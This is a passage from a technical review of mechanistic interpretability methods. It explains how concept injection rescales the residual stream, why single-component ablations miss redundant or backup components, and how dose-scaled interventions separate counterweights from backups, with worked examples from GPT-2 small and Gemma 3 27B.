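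### The injection rescales the stream as well

A concept injection lengthens the stream, so the normalisation scales the original content down before any ablation takes place. Zou and colleagues define injection strength $\alpha$ as a multiple of the stream's own length. If the vector is at right angles to the stream, the new length is $\sqrt{1 + \alpha^2}$ times the old one, and later components receive the original content at

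$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \alpha^2}}$$

of its former scale. This is 71% at strength 1, 45% at strength 2 and 24% at strength 4.

Studies define strength differently. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a strength of 4 multiplies the concept vector itself by 4, and that vector has an average length of 4,664 in Gemma 3 27B at layer 37. How much this scales down the original content depends on the length of the residual stream at that layer, so the 24% figure does not apply to those experiments.

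This dilution could produce some "yes" answers even if the model detects nothing. Suppose the logit for "no" is normally 5 higher than the logit for "yes", and the injected vector adds equally to both. If the original content reaches the output at 24% of its scale, the gap shrinks to 1.2. "No" is still more likely, but a model that samples between the two answers would say "yes" 23% of the time instead of 0.7%. The real effect would be weaker if later layers added enough to the stream to reduce the vector's share of it.

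But dilution alone probably doesn't explain the reports. A random vector of the same length dilutes the content about as much, yet Lindsey's random vectors rarely produced a report. When Zou and colleagues injected random directions, the models named the right position less often than chance. In Gemma 3 27B, the length of a concept vector also predicted detection poorly across 500 concepts (a correlation of −0.15), though this is a weak test because the lengths typically varied by only about a fifth.

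Dilution may still contribute to one of the internal patterns in that model. Macar and colleagues studied features, the units of a separately trained network that imitates an MLP in a more interpretable form. Some gate features, which promote "No", are most active without an injection and become less active as the injection strength grows in either direction. Dilution would produce the same pattern, because the formula above gives the same value for $\alpha$ and $-\alpha$. But earlier features, called evidence carriers, also respond to the injection and suppress the gate features. When the evidence carriers were disabled, the leading gate feature became about twice as active at the same injection strength. Disabling them would not have changed dilution much, so the suppression must also have another source.

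### Ablations and comparisons after an injection

A strong injection can also change how important a later component appears. Suppose the head supplies 1 of a margin of 5, and the injection adds a vector of length 40 at right angles to everything else. We again assume that the vector favours neither answer and that no other component responds.

| | No injection | Injection of length 40 |
|---|---|---|
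| Stream length, with and without the head | 10 and 8.5 | 41.2 and 40.9 |
| Margin, with and without the head | 5 and 4.71 | 1.21 and 0.98 |
| Loss in logits | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Loss as a share of the margin | 6% | 19% |

The injected vector makes up nearly all of the residual stream's length, so removing the head barely changes the divisor, and rescaling no longer hides the loss. The injection also makes the divisor larger, which shrinks the head's contribution. Under injection, the head therefore looks less important when its effect is measured in logits and more important when it is measured as a percentage, although its output is the same in both runs. Researchers need to rule this out before claiming that a component matters mainly under injection.

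Comparisons between injection layers are also difficult because a vector of fixed length dilutes the original content less where the stream is longer. Rushing and Nanda cite earlier work showing that the stream's length grows exponentially with depth. A vector of length 40 is four times as long as an early stream of length 10, but only as long as a later stream of length 40, where it would leave the original content at 71% of its scale. Macar and colleagues take each concept vector from the layer where they inject it, so the vector's length can change with depth too. In their results, detection peaks for injections at middle layers, which may partly reflect how strongly the vector dilutes the context there, as well as what later layers do. Setting the vector's strength relative to the stream, as Zou and colleagues do, would make the initial dilution the same at every layer.

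### Gemma 3's extra normalisation

In Gemma 3, each MLP's output passes through an RMSNorm of its own before it joins the stream. With $a^l$ for whatever the attention part adds, the update becomes

$$z^l = z^{l-1} + a^l + g^l \odot \frac{m^l}{\sigma(m^l)}.$$

The extra normalisation is another place where removing one part scales up the others. Suppose an MLP's output has two parts at right angles, with lengths 3 and 4, giving a total length of 5. Removing the part of length 3 before the extra normalisation makes the other part a quarter larger after it. Macar and colleagues avoid this in their feature experiments by making each change after the extra normalisation, so the other features in the layer keep their scale. Normalisation in later layers and before the unembedding can still compensate.

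The extra step also limits how a later MLP can repair a loss. Because the learned factors $g^l$ largely determine the length of what the MLP writes to the residual stream, it can raise the logit of "yes" by changing the direction of its raw output, but not by scaling that output up.

When an experimenter replaces a whole MLP's output with an average, the effect depends on whether they insert the average before or after the extra normalisation. The average of many vectors of equal length is shorter than each of them unless they all point the same way. If the average is inserted after the normalisation, the layer adds a shorter vector than usual to the stream, which can shorten the stream and scale up everything else. If it is inserted before, the normalisation rescales it to about the usual length.

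To check how much rescaling affects such a result, the experimenter can repeat the ablation with all later divisors frozen at their values from the injected run. Freezing them at values from the uninjected run instead would also undo the dilution that the injection caused. At strength 4, as Zou and colleagues define it, the original content would return to full scale and the injected vector would reach later layers at about four times its normal size.

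## Why do one-at-a-time tests miss components that back each other up?

Ablation tests are based on the idea that a component causes a behaviour if the behaviour would have been different without it. The philosopher David Lewis gave this idea its standard form in 1973. But when two components can each produce the behaviour alone, removing either one leaves the other in place, so an experimenter who tests them separately may conclude that neither matters.

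### Two rocks and a bottle

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies a well-known example from the philosophy of causation to neural networks. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, both rocks hit at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. If either of them had not thrown, the other's rock would still have broken the bottle, so by Lewis's test neither throw made a difference. Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that several causes operate at once and each is sufficient.

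Now suppose that Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, which Billy's rock would otherwise have broken. This is preemption, in which one cause produces an effect and so prevents another from producing it. Mueller counts the backup heads of GPT-2 small and the Hydra effect as preemption, because the backups take over only once the usual component is removed.

To handle preemption, *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) considers whether the outcome would depend on the cause if one ignored the backup process, a remedy philosophers use. One way to ignore the backup is to hold some facts at their actual values, as in the definition of cause that *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) takes from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle and take away Suzy's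 throw, the bottle survives, so her throw counts as a cause. An experimenter who freezes later components to measure a direct effect does much the same thing.

Freezing does not help with overdetermination. When both rocks hit together, holding Billy's hit at its actual value means his rock still breaks the bottle after the other throw is removed.

Mueller imagines two neurons that both excite a third, whose response has an upper limit. Either neuron alone brings the third close to that limit, so removing one changes little. In 2024 he knew of no confirmed case in a large language model of this kind of simultaneous overdetermination, where two causes act at once and either would be enough. He noted that causes in a network usually add up, so removing one has a measurable effect. But researchers often keep only the components whose effect exceeds some threshold, and two components that contribute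 to the same behavior can both fall below it.

### AND, OR and ADDER arrangements

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways that several components (the senders) can drive a later one (the receiver). In an AND arrangement, the receiver responds only if all its senders are active. In an OR arrangement, one active sender is enough. In an ADDER arrangement, each sender contributes its own amount regardless of the others.

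An experimenter finds different senders depending on whether the test takes the signal out of a component (noising) or puts it in (denoising). Heimersheim and Nanda had already worked through the AND and OR cases. The table shows what happens when the experimenter changes one of two senders.

| Arrangement | Noising one sender | Denoising one sender |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Receiver switches off | No change, because the other sender is still inactive |
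| OR | No change, because the other sender is still active | Receiver switches on |
| ADDER | Receiver loses that sender's share | Receiver gains that sender's share |

Noising and denoising one sender at a time therefore both find every part of an ADDER arrangement. Noising also finds every part of an AND but can miss all of an OR, and denoising does the reverse. Mueller likewise recommends both removing a component where it is active and activating it where it is not.

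Chen and colleagues also built the arrangements in a one-layer toy transformer with two heads. For AND and OR, each head outputs 1, so the receiver gets $x = 2$ when both are present. $\mathrm{ReLU}$ replaces negative numbers with zero. A receiver that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ acts as an AND, and one that computes $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ acts as an OR. The heads are the same in both cases, so you can't tell from a head's output alone whether another head can stand in for it.

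The order of testing also matters if an experimenter removes components one after another and leaves out those that seem useless. Removing the first sender of an OR pair has no effect, so the experimenter leaves it out. The second sender then looks indispensable because its backup is gone. Testing the two in the opposite order would reverse the results.

Chen and colleagues looked for these arrangements in GPT-2 small using the task about Mary and John. They sorted the connections between components by whether noising, denoising or both had revealed them, then removed one or two that fed the same receiver. Removing one OR connection changed the output little. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one, while for ADDER connections the second removal added much more damage. The OR connections into a receiver almost all came from heads with the same function, whereas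 AND connections usually joined heads with different functions.

So GPT-2 small contains something like the redundancy Mueller was looking for, although this test does not show whether the two senders act at the same time or one steps in for the other. The labels also depend on how many connections each method keeps. If the noising list is much longer than the denoising list, ordinary ADDER connections get mislabeled as AND, so Chen and colleagues kept the two lists about the same length.

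### An example with two evidence carriers

Consider a made-up model in which a gate feature produces a "No" signal, and two evidence carriers, A and B, lower it. Each carrier is 1 when it responds to an injection and 0 otherwise. The strength of the signal is

$$G = \max(0,\ 10 - 6A - 6B),$$

and the model reports a change when $G$ is below 5. (The real carriers in Gemma 3 27B number in the hundreds of thousands and are individually weak, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, but two are enough to show the problem.)

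| Run | Carriers active | "No" signal | Report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected | A and B | 0 | Yes |
| Injected, one carrier removed | A or B | 4 | Yes |
| Injected, both removed | Neither | 10 | No |
| Uninjected | Neither | 10 | No |
| Uninjected, one carrier restored | A or B | 4 | Yes |

Removing one carrier raises the signal from 0 to 4, still below the threshold, so the model's report doesn't change. An experimenter who tests the carriers separately therefore finds neither necessary. Removing both reverses the report, and restoring either one in an uninjected run brings it back.

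Carrier B does exactly the same thing whether or not A is present, so this is not self-repair, and freezing B would not change the result. The loss of A is hidden because the two carriers could together remove 12 from a signal that is only 10 strong, and the threshold leaves further room for the signal to rise.

The threshold also determines how the two carriers combine. If the model reported a change only when the signal was below 3, they would form an AND instead of an OR, because losing either carrier would stop the report and restoring only one would not produce it.

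Measuring the signal itself would reveal the rise from 0 to 4. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measures such as logit differences for exploratory work, because a yes-or-no measure can hide components that contribute without pushing the answer over a threshold. It can also make whichever component happens to push the answer over look solely responsible. But even the continuous measure understates each carrier's effect here, because removing one raises the signal by only 4, although either carrier alone lowers it by 6.

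### What noising measures

The gap between 4 and 6 is an interaction effect. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that noising always includes such a term, which can be positive, negative or zero. Let $a$ be the run with the signal, $a'$ the run without it, and $M$ the component under test. Write $Y(a, M(a'))$ for the output of the run with the signal when $M$ takes its value from the run without it. Denoising measures the pure indirect effect,

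$$PIE = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a'),$$

which is what the component achieves when everything that bypasses it is in its no-signal state. Noising measures

$$Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')) = PIE + INT,$$

where the interaction combines the outputs of four runs:

$$INT = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a').$$

The interaction is how much the component's effect changes when the rest of the network also carries the signal. Every component in a transformer can interact with the rest of the network in this way, because the residual stream carries information around it to later layers.

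Let $Y$ be the amount by which the "No" signal falls, which is 10 with both carriers, 6 with either one alone and 0 with neither. For carrier A, the pure effect is 6, the interaction is $10 - 6 - 6 + 0 = -2$, and noising gives $10 - 6 = 4$. If $Y$ is instead the report, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the pure effect is 1, the interaction is −1, and noising gives 0.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured these quantities in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of sentences. One sentence in each pair was like the one about Mary and John, and the other was a version with three unrelated names, none repeated. The table gives the effects of five heads on the answer margin.

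| Head | Role | Pure effect (denoising) | Interaction | Noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| 10.7 | Lowers the right name's logit | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |
| 5.5 | Induction head | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| 8.6 | Steers attention away from the repeated name | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |

Head 9.9 (L9H9 in the paper's notation) has the largest pure effect of all 144 heads, at $2.575$. Its interaction of $-2.281$ cancels most of this, leaving $0.294$, so the head ranks twelfth under noising. Head 9.6 has the second-largest pure effect, but it ranks 142nd under noising and looks harmful.

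The two rankings can differ greatly across a whole model. Their rank correlation, which would be 1 if they were identical, was 0.15 in GPT-2 medium on this task and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL on a task about completing a range of years. A ranking of heads from noising alone may therefore be a poor guide to what the same heads can do by themselves.

However, a negative interaction does not identify a backup. The four backup heads that behave like name movers all have negative interactions, but when Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the name movers, the noising effect of three of them hardly changed. Head 10.2, whose own interaction is small, became more important, with its noising effect rising from 0.05 to 0.31. A single head's interaction measures its dependence on the rest of the model as a whole, so it cannot show which other component is involved.

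### Why single scores do not add up

To find out whether two particular components overlap, an experimenter has to remove them together. Write $N$ for a noising effect. For components A and B,

$$N_{AB} = N_A + N_B + X_{AB},$$

where $X_{AB}$ is the interaction between the two. In the example with the carriers, each removal raises the "No" signal by 4, but removing both raises it by 10, so $X_{AB} = 2$. A positive value means that each component matters more once the other is gone. This is the opposite sign from the carrier's own interaction of −2, although both numbers come from the same redundancy.

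Vaidyanathan and colleagues found such an overlap between two MLPs in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. They removed MLPs by replacing their outputs with averages. Removing MLP 1 lowered the margin between later and earlier years by 0.374, and removing MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, more than the sum of the separate effects, 0.891. The MLP tests in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* covered one layer at a time, so they cannot reveal this kind of overlap.

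The sum can also be too high. On the task about Mary and John, removing the 26 heads of the documented circuit lowered the margin by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The same ordering held in 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so it was not an artefact of averaging. The other 118 heads help the model while the circuit is intact, and removing them alone lowered the margin by 1.44. Once the circuit is gone, they push the model towards the wrong name, and removing them raised the margin by 1.08.

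The drop in performance after removing a group of components therefore includes the effect of how the remaining components respond. With more than two components, there is also an interaction term for every triple and every larger group. Fully accounting for 26 heads would take about 67 million such terms, so exhaustive testing isn't feasible.

### Distance, curvature and strong injections

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove a limit on how large the interaction between a component and the rest of the network can be. Let $\delta_M$ be the difference in the component's output between the two runs, and $\delta_B$ the difference in everything that bypasses it. Let $\Psi$ be the function that turns the residual stream at that point into the output $Y$. Then

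$$|INT| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max \|\nabla^2 \Psi\|.$$

The last factor is the greatest curvature of $\Psi$ in the region spanned by the four runs. If $\Psi$ is a straight-line function there, the curvature and the interaction are both zero, however far apart the runs are. If the two runs are close together, the interaction is small unless the curvature is very large.

Their measurements fit this. On a subject-verb agreement task, where a single word changes between singular and plural, noising and denoising ranked the heads of GPT-2 small almost identically (a correlation of 0.996). On the Mary and John task, the correlation was 0.919 when the comparison sentence only swapped the names and 0.509 when it used unrelated names. When they gradually moved a head's output from its value in one run to its value in the other, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

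The bound depends on the distance between activations, so it can still be large under concept injection, even though both runs contain the same text. In Gemma 3 27B, an injection at layer 37 with strength 4 adds a vector of length about 18,700 on average, and the residual stream carries that vector past the later components. A stronger injection moves both the component and its bypass further. If both distances grow in proportion to the strength and the curvature stays the same, doubling the strength quadruples the bound.

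The response to an injection is also nonlinear, because Gemma's leading gate feature weakens in both directions of injection, which no linear function could produce. Single-component noising results therefore deserve particular caution when the injection is strong. This caution is an inference from the theorem, since Vaidyanathan and colleagues did not study self-reports, and a high upper bound allows a large interaction but does not guarantee one.

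To see how this could happen, suppose that in the made-up model, a stronger injection makes each carrier remove more from the "No" signal. The effects in the table are changes in that signal's strength.

| Each carrier removes | Signal with two, one and no carriers | Denoising one | Noising one | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2, 6 and 10 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 0, 4 and 10 | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| 12 | 0, 0 and 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 |

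With the weakest injection, the carriers' effects on the signal simply add up, and removing one stops the report. With the strongest, either carrier can silence the gate alone, so noising one has no effect even on a continuous measure. (The theorem requires a smooth function, and this one has a kink at zero, but the four-run formula still holds.)

Weaker injections would reduce the problem, but models then report less often, which leaves less behaviour to explain. Comparing more similar runs can also hide relevant components. When the comparison sentence only swapped the two names, none of the four induction heads ranked in the top 26 under noising, although head 5.5 had ranked second with unrelated names.

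### When a backup looks like an idle component

Preemption is another problem, because a backup can be inactive for as long as the usual component works. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant component can look identical in the intact model on three measurements: the component's activation, the effect of a tiny change in that activation on the output, and the effect of removing the component alone.

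Their proof constructs a model with a primary component, a backup and an irrelevant component. The logits are

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + [\,q + (1-q)\,b\,]\,w,$$

where $q$ is 1 if the primary is present and 0 if it has been removed, $b$ is the backup's activation, and $w$ is the change in the logits that produces the behaviour. The irrelevant component does not appear in the formula. In the intact model, both the backup and the irrelevant component have activation 1.

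While $q = 1$, the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of $b$, so removing the backup or changing it slightly has no effect. The same is true of the irrelevant component. All three measurements are therefore the same for both components, and no score based only on those measurements can distinguish them. Once the primary is removed, the bracket equals $b$ and the backup supplies all of $w$. Removing the backup as well then eliminates the behaviour, whereas removing the irrelevant component still has no effect.

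The proposition shows that such a pair can exist, but not that real backups are fully dormant. Those in GPT-2 small already contribute a little in the intact model. Even so, when Gong and colleagues ranked that model's heads by the effect of removing each one alone, a documented backup ranked above another head only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Denoising can reveal a backup that the injection activates, even when the backup's activity doesn't affect the output of the injected run. But it misses a backup whose output stays at zero while the primary works, because the value copied from the injected run is zero and has no effect. Denoising therefore recovers OR arrangements only if each sender carries the signal in the run that supplies the values.

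The table applies this to two components that can each produce a report alone. In the preemption column, the backup outputs zero until the primary is removed, then replaces it completely.

| Test | Overdetermination | Preemption |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one component | Finds neither | Finds neither |
| Remove one and freeze the other | Finds neither | Finds the primary |
| Restore one in an uninjected run | Finds both | Finds the primary |
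| Remove both | Report stops | Report stops |

Repair is usually partial, so removing the primary component alone often has some effect. Mueller points out that this makes preemption easier to investigate, because an experimenter can remove a known component and look for others that then start to matter. Ablation offers no such starting point in cases of overdetermination.

### Components that work only in combination

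Denoising has the opposite weakness. In GPT-2 small, induction head 5.5 has a noising effect of 1.082, the second largest of any head, but a pure effect of only 0.020. The head helps later heads attend less to the repeated name. The comparison sentence has no repeated name, so the head's output doesn't help there unless other components also take their values from the original sentence.

Nine heads in the circuit do this preparatory work, detecting the repeated name and passing on its position. All nine rank among the top 26 heads under noising, but only head 5.5 does under denoising, in nineteenth place. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore advise against simply subtracting the interaction and ranking heads by their pure effects, since this would discard components that the name movers depend on.

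A mechanism for self-reports could have the same structure. With the weakest injection in the made-up model, each carrier removes 4 from the "No" signal. Restoring one carrier in an uninjected run lowers the signal from 10 to 6, which is still above the threshold, so the model reports nothing. An experimenter using only denoising would dismiss both carriers, even though removing either one from the injected run stops the report. Restoring several components together, as Zou and colleagues did with their sets of 32 heads, lets them act together, but only if the set includes every component the report requires.

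## Does the network react to damage, or was the opposition already there?

An ablation compares a network with a component intact to the same network without it, and doesn't show what happens in between. A later component might respond only once the damage passes some threshold, or it might respond to every small change in the earlier component, including the changes that ordinary text produces. The difference matters for self-report studies because an intervention too small to reach a threshold would still cause a proportional response in the second case. The experiments in this section tested next-word prediction and true-or-false judgements, not self-reports.

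### Three accounts of repair

Wang and colleagues, who discovered the backup name movers in GPT-2 small, described them as heads that take over when the name movers are gone. Gong and colleagues develop this into a general account in which removing a primary component can activate a dormant backup. One of their controls suggests that the backups do not respond to damage in general. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they picked the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much removing them reduced the answer margin and changed the output. They then ranked the remaining heads by how much their importance grew after each removal. A documented backup ranked above another head about 94% of the time after they removed the name movers, compared with 40% after they removed the matched sets.

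Rushing and Nanda doubt that self-repair has a single explanation. They describe it as noisy and unlikely to follow simple rules. They first assumed that self-repair was purposeful. After finding that normalisation causes part of the effect, they suspected that other cases might also be side effects of ablations, which put the network into states that it might never reach on any input.

Their iterative inference hypothesis predicts compensation without a special mechanism, because a later head does a job only if no earlier head has done it. When they added a head's own output to its input, the direct effect of some heads fell in proportion to the amount added, as the hypothesis predicts, but the direct effect of others rose. They also point out that some tasks need specialised heads working in sequence, which many layers making similar corrections could not easily replace.

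*Every Ablation Is a Dose* proposes that some later components always counteract what an earlier component writes, in proportion to its signal. Removing the signal reduces this opposition, so the answer partly recovers without anything having to switch on. Copy suppression and anti-erasure neurons already fit this description. The new claim is that each such component has a fixed coefficient, which an experimenter can measure by varying the size of the intervention.

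### A scale for interventions

The experimenters ran the true-or-false task on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. For each model, they kept the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs. They measured the verdict margin, the average logit of the correct verdict's tokens minus that of the wrong verdict's tokens.

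The core is the experimenters' name for the one or two MLP neurons that carry about half of a model's verdict. Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on a statement and $a'$ its activation on the partner, with midpoint $m = (a + a')/2$ and difference $\Delta = a' - a$. An intervention with dose $\lambda$ sets the neuron to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta.$$

Suppose the activation is 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. At dose +1 the neuron stays at 5. At dose 0 it is at 3, halfway between the two, and is no longer evidence for either verdict. At dose −1 it takes the partner's value of 1, which inverts its signal. The experimenters also tested doses down to −7, which push the neuron far beyond the partner's value.

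To measure what a later component contributes at a given dose, they nested one intervention inside another:

1. They ran the model on the statement with the core set to the chosen dose.
2. They ran it on the partner with the core set to the same dose, which moves the partner's activation by an equal amount in the opposite direction.
3. They repeated the run on the statement, this time replacing the later component's activation with its value from the partner's run, and recorded how far the verdict margin fell.

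The fall in the margin is the component's contribution $E$. The component supports the correct verdict if $E$ is positive and opposes it if $E$ is negative. The core has the same dose with and without the replacement, so the dose's own effect on the margin cancels out.

For component $r$, the proposed law is

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Here $\mathrm{own}_r$ is the component's contribution when the core is neutral, and the slope $\gamma_r$ is how strongly that contribution responds to the core. A component with a negative slope is a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens. A component with a positive slope is a relay, which passes on the core's signal and contributes less as that signal weakens.

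In Qwen, for example, one neuron in layer 27 has a contribution of its own of −1.79 and a slope of −1.16. The law gives a contribution of −2.95 in the intact model, −1.79 with a neutral core and −0.63 with an inverted one. The neuron still opposes the correct verdict when the core is neutral, but an experimenter might call it a backup because its contribution has risen by 1.16. It started to support that verdict only when the experimenters pushed the core past full inversion.

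### How well the law holds

The experimenters tested neurons and similarly small parts of attention heads and MLPs, choosing ones whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. Of the 81 downstream of the core, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, including 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Seven of the other 13 had slopes near zero, and six narrowly missed significance. The ratio of counterweights to relays might be quite different for components chosen in another way.

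To test the straight line, the experimenters fitted it at doses +1, 0 and −1, then predicted the contributions at +½ and −½. The out-of-sample $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than an average, ranged from 0.65 in Mistral to 0.91 in Llama. This is good evidence for a smooth response but weaker evidence for a straight line, because a quadratic curve reduced the noise-scaled squared error by a factor of six. Most components also left their line soon after full inversion, when their responses levelled off, and only ten of the 68 stayed on it.

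The size of a slope is partly predictable from the weights, without running the model. The experimenters measured how closely the direction in which the core writes matches the directions that a later component reads. Within each model, the rank correlation between this match and the size of the slope was between 0.55 and 0.82. The match does not predict the slope's sign, and it correlates about equally well with the component's contribution in the intact model, so it is not specific to the slope. Still, it supports the view that the relationship is a property of the trained network. The same pattern appears in these models before instruction training. Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the changes checked, so it is not a good alternative explanation.

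The experimenters then applied the method to GPT-2 small on the task about Mary and John. They paired each sentence with a copy in which the two names were swapped, and used name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Ten other heads in the known circuit come late enough to respond. Seven followed the law, all as counterweights. The copy-suppression head 10.7 had the steepest slope, −0.886, which was seven times as large as the next. Two heads had slopes too close to zero to distinguish from no response.

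The tenth, head 11.10, had a nonlinear response. The experimenters suspected that it received the core's signal mainly through head 10.7, so they included 10.7 in the core and repeated the test. Head 11.10's response then became linear, with a slope nearly four times as large. The count of seven is somewhat uncertain, however, because all ten heads had reliable slopes when the experimenters measured their contributions exactly as in the true-or-false task. The predictions for the held-out doses were less accurate with that measurement.

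### Ordinary ablations deliver uncontrolled doses

Any replacement value $v$ for a core neuron corresponds to some dose,

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

The same replacement can therefore be a large intervention on one statement and a small one on another. The table shows made-up examples for two true statements. The core neuron's activation is 5 on the first statement and 1 on its partner, compared with 3.2 on the second statement and 2.8 on its partner.

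| Replacement value | Dose for 5 and 1 | Dose for 3.2 and 2.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −1.5 | −15 |
| Average activation of 3.5 | +0.25 | +2.5 |
| 5, from another true statement | +1 | +10 |
| 1, from another false statement | −1 | −10 |

Zero ablation neutralises the signal only if the midpoint is zero. In the first pair, it pushes the true statement past full inversion. For the false statement, it moves the neuron from 1 to 0, further from the value for a true statement, which strengthens the signal it was supposed to remove.

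Mean ablation is neutral on average if the reference set contains equal numbers of true and false statements. But a pair with similar activations can receive a large dose, and some doses in the four models reached a size of 5.1. In GPT-2 small, mean ablation moved head 9.9 outside the range between its two natural values on 8% of pairs, and head 9.6 on 40%.

The effect of resample ablation depends on which input supplies the replacement. A statement with the same verdict may leave the core almost unchanged, while one with the opposite verdict inverts it. This could explain some of the scatter that Rushing and Nanda found when they resampled heads on general text, since a counterweight with a fixed slope would respond differently to each replacement. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because in Pythia-160M different neurons did most of the repair on different tokens. Varying the size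 of the change fed to one fixed set of counterweights would not produce that pattern.

### Two kinds of backup

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how the noising effects of heads in GPT-2 small change when the name movers are removed. The table lists these changes beside the slopes from *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. A positive change means the head helps more, or harms less, without the name movers.

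| Head | Slope | Change in noising effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | −0.886 | +1.52 (from −1.25 to +0.27) |
| 11.2 | −0.127 | +0.60 (from −0.36 to +0.24) |
| 10.2 | −0.084 | +0.26 (from 0.05 to 0.31) |
| 11.9 | −0.018 | +0.07 |
| 10.10 | −0.018 | At most 0.02 either way |
| 10.6 | −0.012, not reliable | +0.10 |
| 10.1 | −0.004, not reliable | At most 0.02 either way |

The sizes are not directly comparable because one study exchanged the names for two name movers, while the other replaced the outputs of all three with outputs from sentences about unrelated people. But the order is similar, and the three heads with the steepest slopes also changed the most. The main mismatch is head 10.6, whose importance grew although its slope was not reliable.

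Heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 are the three documented backups whose effect hardly changes. The network's structure helps explain this for head 9.0, which runs in parallel with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in the same layer. The third name mover comes later, so removing the name movers cannot change head 9.0's output. Wang and colleagues selected backups by the size of their direct effect after the removal, not by how much it had grown, so a head that always contributes a modest amount could be selected. These three heads seem to be spare capacity rather than backups in the strict sense of components whose contribution grows.

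Heads such as 10.2 do contribute more after the removal, but this doesn't settle which account is right, because a negative slope can describe either a backup that becomes more active or a head that opposes the answer less. "Opposition" describes heads 10.7 and 11.2 well, since they harm the answer in the intact model. It suits head 10.2 less well, because that head already helps slightly. The name movers appear to hold head 10.2 back, as iterative inference would also predict.

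Gong and colleagues observed that the backups' outputs grew smoothly as the name movers weakened, which is evidence against a sudden switch in these heads. But the result is compatible with all three accounts. It fits recruitment if recruitment can be gradual, and constant opposition if the coefficients are roughly fixed.

Some evidence also suggests that the coefficients depend on the state of the rest of the network. In Mistral, changing both core neurons together shifted the opposing components by more than the sum of the shifts from changing each one alone, at least for the smaller interventions. If the responses were linear and independent, the combined shift would equal that sum. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* attributes the difference to the fact that changing only one core neuron leaves the other still carrying part of the signal.

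### What would separate the accounts

A more decisive test would compare small and large interventions on the same component. Suppose a core component normally contributes 2 to an answer margin. The table compares a counterweight that always offsets 40% of the loss with a backup that switches on once the dose falls below +¼.

| Dose | Loss from the core | Repair by the counterweight | Repair by the switched backup |
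|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +½ | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| −½ | 3 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| −1 | 4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Both would show the same repair at dose 0, but they would respond differently to the small intervention at +½. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* acknowledges that a component that barely responds near the intact state and becomes active only after an ablation would be an exception to its account. Its experiments do not rule out such components elsewhere in these models or on other tasks.

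Strengthening the core could be just as informative. At a dose of +2, a counterweight should oppose the answer more than it does in the intact model, while a dormant backup is already inactive and cannot become less active. The experimenters tested no doses above +1. Rushing and Nanda came close to such a test when they added a head's output to its own input, and the heads whose effect fell in proportion behaved as a counterweight would.

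### What this would mean for self-reports

Concept injection leaves the text unchanged, so a component's values in the injected and uninjected runs are natural choices for +1 and −1 on this scale. Giving the component its uninjected value is then a dose of exactly −1 in every trial. Replacing its value with an average from uninjected runs, as Macar and colleagues did with the MLPs of Gemma 3 27B, should give a dose close to −1 if those runs are similar. Self-report studies can therefore avoid much of the variation in dose that affects ordinary ablations.

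A full swap tests only one size of intervention, so an experimenter could also set the component to mixtures of its two values and record the logit of "yes" minus that of "no" for each mixture. If constant opposition explains the repair, the repair should vary smoothly with the size of the intervention. Under the straight-line law, halving the intervention would halve both the loss and the repair, so a gentler ablation would hide the same share of the component's contribution. But the experimenter could measure the slopes with small interventions and use them to estimate how much repair a full swap would cause.

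This prediction extrapolates from a small test on GPT-2 and one task in four models, where the experimenters read the verdict from a single token. A self-report is usually several sentences long, and the model's first words can influence the rest. A strong injection may also push components outside the range in which the law holds. In Gemma 3 27B, the leading gate feature becomes less active as the injection grows in either direction, so its response to injection strength is not linear. The signal also reaches that gate through very many weak evidence carriers, whereas the true-or-false verdict depends heavily on one or two neurons.

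The scale suits detection better than identification. Detection has two cases, injected and uninjected, so one number can describe any point on the line between them. Identification involves many possible concepts, and later components may respond to different distinctions among them, so the same replacement could be a large dose for one component and almost none for another.

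## What did layer-by-layer tests find in Gemma 3 27B?

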